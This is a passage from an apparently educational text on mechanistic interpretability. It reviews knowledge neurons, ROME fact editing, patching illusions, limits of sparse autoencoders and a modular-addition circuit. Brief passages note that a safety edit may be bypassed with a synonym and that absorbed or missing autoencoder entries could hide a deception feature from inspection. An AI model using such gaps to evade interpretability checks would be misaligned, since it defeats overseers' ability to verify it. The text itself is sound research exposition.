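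### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT. They wrote each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. For each fact, they gave BERT several prompts with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

For each prompt, they scored every feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank:

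$$\text{score} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer at a given activation. The method raises the activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in $P$. The integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, so the score estimates how much the probability of the right answer would fall if a researcher set that neuron alone to zero.

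For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, then discarded any that did not recur across most prompts for the same fact. The second step should remove neurons that respond to a prompt's wording instead of the fact. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations.

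Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. But Dai and colleagues had selected the knowledge neurons for their effect on the answer, so some drop was almost guaranteed. A 29% drop also leaves most of the probability intact, which is odd if the fact is stored in these neurons.

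Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the value of each knowledge neuron and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they changed random neurons instead. They presented this as a proof of concept.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their version, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

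1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, and let the computation continue.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.32 in the restored run. Restoring the activation, which is a form of denoising, then has an effect of 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30.

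Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject ("Needle" here) recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the subject's last token, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. A peak in their tracing results reflects a range of layers, because they restored the feed-forward outputs of about ten neighbouring layers at a time.

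### Rewriting a fact

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats a layer's whole second matrix $W$ as a memory, in which a key is the pattern of activation across all the neurons and the value is the layer's output. This differs from Geva and colleagues' view, where each neuron is a separate memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

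1. It finds the key $k_*$ by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the neurons' activations at the last token.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower does not turn into something else.
3. It changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

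$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The method uses the matrix $C$, which describes how keys vary across ordinary text, to disturb other memories as little as possible. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and keys have length 1, a key whose dot product with $k_*$ is 0.1 has its output shifted by a tenth of the full change. The change has rank one, so it always shifts the output along the same vector, by an amount that depends on the input.

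Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the false answer more probable every time, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model described Curie as collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister, and still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

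On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, the same region that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Whether the best place to edit is where the fact is

To correct a document in a filing cabinet, you have to find the right drawer. The analogy therefore suggests the candidate inference that researchers should find where a network keeps a fact and edit it there. Meng and colleagues seemed to find support for this, but they compared averages over many facts. If the inference is right, it should also hold for individual facts, so a fact that tracing finds in layer 18 should be easier to change there than in layer 6.

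Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4–9, the range that researchers usually edit. For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to edit the fact at each of the same layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

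$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.92 scores 0.72/0.80 = 0.9.

At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. They also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, or from both together. A value of 1 means perfect prediction:

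| Editing method | Layer only | Tracing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME, over five layers | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 |
| Further training of one layer | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Further training of five layers | 0.775 | 0.055 | 0.777 |

Once you know which layer somebody edited, knowing where tracing located the fact tells you almost nothing more about whether the edit worked.

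ROME alone would be a weak test, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. With the other three methods, the choice of layer left more of the variation in scores unexplained, and tracing did not explain it either. Hase and colleagues also considered whether facts might be spread across every layer. They repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the result barely changed.

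They then tried other kinds of editing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The task closest to causal tracing required the edited model to give the right answer even when its input contained noise. Tracing did help here, but it improved the prediction by only about 0.03.

The residual stream may explain why an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose layer 18 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". If a researcher edits layer 6 so that its output ends up adding 10 to the score of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", although layer 18 is unchanged and still promotes "Seattle". Hase and colleagues similarly propose that an edit to one layer can override information that builds up across others. They find it surprising that edits to so many layers would work, since later layers depend on receiving the right input. This is less surprising given the layers-as-painters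 experiments, in which Llama2 tolerated changes to the order of its middle layers. The success of edits at many layers also fits Meng and colleagues' guess that any middle layer could hold any fact.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing identifies which activations carry information about the answer, whereas editing identifies where a change to the weights can alter it. A successful edit at some layer is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored there. They still see some value in tracing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME also works best on average.

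### Whether the neurons contain knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They searched BERT for the neurons that make it predict "these" or "those" before a plural noun, and "this" or "that" before a singular one. The method identified the same plural neuron for every noun they tested with "these" or "those", and the same singular neuron for 93% of the nouns tested with "this" and 75% of the nouns tested with "that". By the method's own measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and the grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons.

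When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely, even though the search had not included them. So did "scattered", which is not plural but tends to come before plural nouns. The researchers infer that the neuron reflects which words often occur together, not a rule of grammar. Setting the neurons to zero changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases.

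The grammar results alone don't rule out a store of facts, because the same layers could handle grammar and also store facts. A stronger argument against one comes from testing edited facts with different prompts. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" and "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. On larger sets of facts, ROME changed the answer to the original prompt in at least 96% of cases, but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

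Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, and took this to mean that the model stores the two directions separately. That is possible, but it would make the filing cabinet a less useful analogy. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" have separate records, each record is closer to an association between words than to a fact.

Other researchers tested whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it, which they call ripple effects. Niu and colleagues describe an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that Humphrey went to university in Boston instead of Dublin. In a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, edited models passed tests of this kind about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rephrasings. If a model answered such questions by looking up the university and then its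 city, changing the university should have been enough. The lower rate suggests either that the model often reaches the answer by a route that the edit doesn't affect, or that the edit doesn't supply the information that later layers use to look up the city.

### A patch that works in the wrong place

A successful intervention can mislead researchers about the mechanism even when they change activations instead of weights. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher computes

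$$h_B' = h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

where $h_B$ is the activation to change and $h_A$ is the one to copy from. The result matches $h_A$ along $v$ and $h_B$ in every other direction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first varies with the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. If input A produces (2, 0) and input B produces (0, 0), patching either number from A into B has no effect on the output.

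We now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its dot product with $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying that by $v$ gives (1, 1), so both numbers rise by 1. The second number is no longer 0, and the output changes. The activations differ only in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the second number, which is normally inactive.

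Makelov and colleagues' example adds a third number, which normally determines the output. For an input $x$, the activation is $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals $x$. Patching the third number from input 2 into input 0 changes the output from 0 to 2. Patching the diagonal instead produces the activation $(1, 1, 0)$, and the output is also 2 × 1 + 0 = 2. A researcher who saw only the outputs could not tell the two patches apart.

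They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Makelov and colleagues searched a feed-forward layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers for a direction that carries the repeated name's position, although the original study had found that the layer contributes little. They measured how far each patch moved the score difference between the two names towards the wrong name, with 100% meaning that the difference disappears:

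| What they patched in the feed-forward layer | Effect |
|---|---|
| All the neurons | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that the layer's second matrix ignores | 0% |
| The rest of that direction | 13.5% |

Patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer slightly favoured the right name. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that does nothing alone, as in the example with the diagonal. In the residual stream, a search found a direction with an effect of 140.7%, and most of that effect remained after a similar part was removed. Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this problem because they have more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so the second matrix maps at least three-quarters of the dimensions to zero.

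The same problem can affect ROME. Patching the neurons along $v$ adds a multiple of $Wv$ to the layer's output, and a rank-one edit also adds a multiple of one fixed vector. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit. An edit can therefore work by opening a pathway that the model did not use before, even if the fact was not stored in that layer. This could explain Hase and colleagues' result, though it does not show that every successful edit works this way.

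But the labels in the three-number example depend on how we divide up the activation, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. The activation $(x, 0, x)$ has a component of $x/\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal, and the output changes by $\sqrt{2}$ for each unit in that direction, so the diagonal contributes exactly $x$. The other diagonal, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, contributes $-x$, and the third number contributes $x$. In this division, the last two contributions cancel, and the supposedly illusory direction accounts for the whole output.

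Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions in real models were artefacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that in a real network, redividing the activation to make the illusion disappear would mean mixing the feed-forward layer with other components, such as the residual stream. They also thought it unlikely that so many layers contain signals that happen to cancel. The reply is a good reason not to use the test to define a real mechanism, but the patch is still not sufficient evidence of one, because a search optimised for a particular output may find a way to produce it that the network does not normally use.

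Researchers seldom discuss this possibility in their own work. Lin and Liu examined ten prominent interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims.

### Editing without locating

The storage analogy was right in several ways. Feed-forward neurons respond to recognisable patterns and promote particular words, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that they compare well with features from sparse autoencoders, which are designed to be interpretable. Causal tracing showed that the middle feed-forward layers matter most at a specific point in the text, which few people would have guessed. Treating a matrix as a memory also led directly to an editing method that changes a model's answer about one subject while leaving its answers about similar subjects mostly unchanged.

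The store analogy went wrong by suggesting that each fact has one record in one place. Later work has treated recall as a process with several parts. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) searched both attention and feed-forward layers, and looked for "query neurons" that activate the "value neurons" that promote an answer. A researcher who ablates only a value neuron would miss the query neurons that activate it.

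Researchers no longer always locate a fact before editing a model. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) still ran causal tracing on its small two-layer model before choosing to edit the first layer. *CounterMoral* (2026) skipped the tracing when it used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, and edited a software toolkit's default layer. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that skipping the tracing does little harm to the edits, at least for simple facts. But default layers may come from average tracing results, as layer 6 in GPT-J does.

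An edit is easier to locate than the fact it replaces. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to a single layer, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use that property to identify the edited layer. The filing cabinet analogy describes the edit well because ROME puts it in one place.

Barez and colleagues include knowledge editing among the ways that interpretability could make AI safer. For safety, it matters a great deal whether an edit removes a fact or only changes an answer. If a developer edits a model to stop it from explaining how to make a dangerous chemical, but the edit works for only one of the chemical's names, a user may still get the instructions by using another name.

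## Features as entries in a dictionary

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers who want to know what a network represents often look for directions in activation space instead. They describe each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. In signal processing, people call such a list a dictionary and each vector in it an atom. Interpretability researchers have often expected the list to be complete, its entries to be indivisible, and only one list to be correct, although the signal-processing terms imply none of this.

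### More features than dimensions

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each position, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. A language model probably needs far more features than that, since it stores information about many thousands of people, places and topics. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An active feature then looks like weak activity in the features it overlaps with. This interference does little harm if few features are active at once.

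Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really do this. They invented a set of features, and trained networks to squeeze the features' values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose three features share two dimensions. If they are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

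$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

With $b = 0$, the network recovers each feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with its direction:

| Features with value 1 | $h$ | Dot products | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
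| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly because ReLU removes the interference. If two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. When each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs. A network that gave two features a dimension each and ignored the third would make a mistake on 5% of inputs. When each feature is active half of the time, two or more are active together so often that the triangle has no advantage.

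Mathematicians had already studied a similar problem under the name of compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements when most of the numbers are zero. In the analogy, the features are the long list and the activation is the set of measurements. Elhage and colleagues chose to recover the features with $W^\top$ partly because compressed sensing suggested that the columns of $W$ would be nearly at right angles. They also borrowed a limit. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the number of features that $m$ dimensions can hold is at most proportional to

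$$\frac{m}{p \log(1/p)}$$

Leaving out the constant, that is about 22 features per dimension when $p$ is 1% and 145 when it is 0.1%.

When a toy network had only two dimensions for five features that were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues calculated the best arrangement for each combination of rarity and importance, and the trained networks switched abruptly between arrangements much as predicted. The researchers expected real networks to use superposition too, but were much less sure that the neat shapes would appear outside toy models.

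### Learning the list

The researchers knew the correct list of features in the toy networks because they had invented it. Compressed sensing likewise assumes that we know how the measurements combine the original numbers. Researchers don't know the directions in a real language model and have to learn them from its activations, so the guarantees of compressed sensing don't automatically apply.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

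$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the entries of the dictionary, and $f_i$ is how strongly entry $i$ is active. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises using many entries. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ most active entries.

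The researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. Each used roughly 35 to 44 entries per activation on average, but the squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest.

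The entries come without names. To label one, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active, or asks a language model to read them and write a description. Researchers often check whether the description predicts when the entry will be active on new text.

The equations don't imply that the list of features is complete or unique, or that the features are indivisible. Lin and Liu count all three among the unstated assumptions of prominent work on sparse autoencoders. Real dictionaries have none of these properties, since publishers disagree about which words to include and define every word using other words. The expectation that features would have these properties comes more from chemistry, where a short table lists every element, and from the hope that networks would be similar.

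### Missing entries

If a dictionary is complete, a longer one should contain only finer versions of the same entries. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries between autoencoders, a method they call stitching. For each entry in a larger autoencoder, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then added the entry to the smaller autoencoder and checked whether its reconstructions improved.

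Adding entries with a similarity below about 0.7 tended to reduce the smaller autoencoder's error, so those entries supplied information it lacked. Adding entries above 0.7 tended to increase the error, because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information and now counted it twice. Of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 entries, 657 (43%) had no close match among the smaller one's 768. Adding all the entries below the threshold reduced the smaller one's error by almost 10%.

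One of the missing entries responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller list had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this entry was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

A list of 768 vectors was unlikely to be complete for a stream of 768 numbers, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the same thing happened at each doubling up to 12,288 entries, and in two autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, although the threshold there was 0.4. These experiments don't rule out a complete list at a much larger size, and Leask and colleagues didn't test the largest autoencoders that companies have trained. Still, a researcher who finds no entry for a concept can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

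### Dividing the atoms

Making the list longer causes a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A short list might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and a longer one might have nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, a blue square produces their sum. The six-entry list reconstructs this sum with two entries active at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. The nine-entry list reconstructs it equally well with a single "blue square" entry active at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the combinations, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

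To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of an ordinary one, treating each entry's direction as an activation to rebuild. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each original entry. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split an entry for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

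A language model then read the descriptions of an entry's parts and had to pick which of five entries they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled entries from an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, and replacing the parts with those entries made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

So the entries can be divided into parts, unlike atoms in the original sense of the word. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original entries, so the parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully describe it. The experiment also didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the parts separately. A method designed to find sparse combinations may find some that are convenient for describing the vectors but irrelevant to the network. We can't tell from the decomposition alone whether "Einstein" or "scientist" is the better unit.

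### Entries with unexplained gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more troublesome result of the same penalty. The word "short" starts with S, so an autoencoder with one entry for "short" and another for "starts with S" would have to use both whenever the word appears. It can reduce the penalty by letting the "short" entry absorb part of the general one. The "short" entry then includes the "starts with S" direction, and the general entry stays off for that word.

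They first reproduced this with four invented features at right angles in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. An autoencoder with four entries recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could be active only if a more general one was, the entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One entry in an early layer looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't respond to "short". A second entry did, and its direction had a small component along the direction that a linear probe used to identify words starting with S. This component was about a fifth as large as the first entry's, but the second entry was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much.

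Chanin and colleagues checked this with ablation. Removing the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to give the word's first letter. After they took the probe's direction out of the entry, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is much stronger evidence than a list of top examples, which would have shown a clean "starts with S" entry without revealing the gap.

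Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had published. It was more common in autoencoders with longer lists and in those that used fewer entries at a time, so a researcher who lengthens a list to find missing entries may create more gaps in the existing ones. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general entry does not activate at all and one other entry clearly takes its place.

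### Days of the week

The dictionary analogy also suggests that each feature has its own entry and that the order of the entries doesn't matter. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that don't fit on a single line. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together.

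They grouped autoencoder entries with similar directions, rebuilt activations using one group at a time, and examined the shapes that appeared. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. If Monday is day 0, the position of day $k$ is roughly

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

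Seven separate entries could name the days, but the fact that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday is in the arrangement of the entries.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, while GPT-2 got only 8, despite having the circle. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the point for the starting day to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

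The autoencoder helped here, even though no single entry represented the feature by itself. In layer 8 of Mistral, changing the day along the circle found from autoencoder entries made the new answer outscore the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. Using the same two circles in layer 6 gave a lead of 2.32 with the autoencoder's circle and no lead with the fitted one.

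However, the circle also suggests candidate inferences. On a clock face, a point between two hours represents a time between them, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the inference in *Spokes, not a Ring* by intervening on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's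 plane changed it by one to two hours.

Moving the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly in between. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. In that respect, the dictionary analogy, with one entry per day, fits better than it first appeared to. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete, so the result may not hold for something continuous such as colour.

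They also cite a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which reports that Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues. Moving a point around the circle changes which day the model starts from, but it doesn't show that the model counts forward by rotating the point.

### Whether there is one correct list

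Two autoencoders of the same size mostly learn similar entries. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the entries in one had a match in another with a similarity above 0.7. Entries differ mainly between autoencoders of different sizes, and researchers cannot tell from the training which size is right.

Even if two autoencoders learned the same features, those features could be wrong, because both autoencoders have the same training objective and could share its biases, such as the preference for "blue square". Joshi and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved that no method can recover the hidden causes of data from the data without further assumptions. They describe a newer kind of autoencoder, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. Under its assumptions, it is guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary, except for their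 order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

Readable labels don't prove that the list is correct either. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automatically written descriptions of the entries scored about as well as they did for trained transformers. This is probably for the same reason that probes worked on BERT with random weights. Entries can respond to particular words even when the transformer is untrained, and a language model can describe those entries accurately.

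The result means that the score can't distinguish what the network learned from what was already in its input, though the entries from a trained network may still be meaningful. A researcher can check whether an entry reflects learning by running the same autoencoder and labelling procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the network. An entry that passes this check still needs a causal test.

### Useful lists

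Many researchers reply that a list doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Leask and colleagues agree, and recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. In their tests on eight datasets, the best size for identifying a property from a single entry varied by dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger autoencoders generally did worse.

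On this defence, autoencoder entries should be judged by how useful they are, and the results have been mixed. When Chanin and colleagues compared autoencoder entries with linear probes at identifying first letters, no autoencoder matched the probes. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes that used autoencoder entries did worse than ordinary linear probes on kinds of prompts that were missing from their training data. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

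These comparisons somewhat understate the usefulness of autoencoders. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought of, such as the weekday circles. But if the concept is known and examples are available, there is little reason to expect an autoencoder to do better than a probe.

Joshi and colleagues raise a different worry about judging a method only by whether it works. A list that works on today's test may fail on new kinds of input, and researchers can't predict when unless they know what the entries correspond to. This worry seems right for any system that has to keep working unsupervised, though it matters less when researchers use a list to get ideas that they then test.

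Much of the recent research uses autoencoders in that second way. In their study of truth probes, for example, Tiwari and colleagues removed features to see which ones the model relied on. Other researchers steer models by turning entries up or down. A variant called a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, which makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect the next. Researchers in 2026 were also asking whether autoencoders can recover whole shapes, such as the weekday circle, instead of single directions.

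Elhage and colleagues cared most about the most demanding use of a feature dictionary. They hoped researchers could list every feature in a network and then show, for example, that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. That argument requires a complete list, and each entry must activate whenever its feature is present. With the autoencoders tested so far, a feature for deception could be missing from the list, or its entry could fail to activate because a more specific one had absorbed it.

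## Trained networks as compiled programs

Some researchers want to recover a network's whole computation as well as its features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm. This aim comes with an analogy to reverse engineering software. A compiler translates a program's readable source code into machine code, a long string of numbers for a processor to run, and reverse engineers work out from the machine code what the program does.

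Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this with interpretability as follows:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Machine code | Weights |
| The processor or virtual machine that runs it | The architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| A variable | A neuron or feature direction |

Olah uses the mapping to explain how anyone could understand a network that accepts an enormous number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, so nobody could check them all. Programmers face the same problem and solve it by reading the code, which, like a network's weights, is a finite description of what happens on every input.

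The mapping also suggests where to start. The statement y = x + 5 tells us little if we don't know what x and y stand for, so reverse engineers have to divide memory into variables and work out what each one means. Olah infers that dividing activations into understandable features is arguably the central task of interpretability, but doesn't expect the work to be easy or to produce short answers, because reverse engineering a large program is hard too.

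Unlike a trained network, a compiled program came from source code that somebody wrote, so the reverse engineer knows that a readable version once existed. The claim that a network's weights contain a readable algorithm is a candidate inference from the analogy, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on small networks that do arithmetic.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 hours and worked out its algorithm, which has three steps. With $n$ hours, they are:

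1. Turn each input into a point on a circle. The number $a$ becomes $\cos(2\pi k a/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/n)$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the two points to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
3. Give every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

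With seven hours and $k = 1$, the number 3 is at 154° and 5 is at 257°. Their sum is 411°, which is the same direction as 51°, the position of 1. The scores for 3 + 5 at each frequency are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
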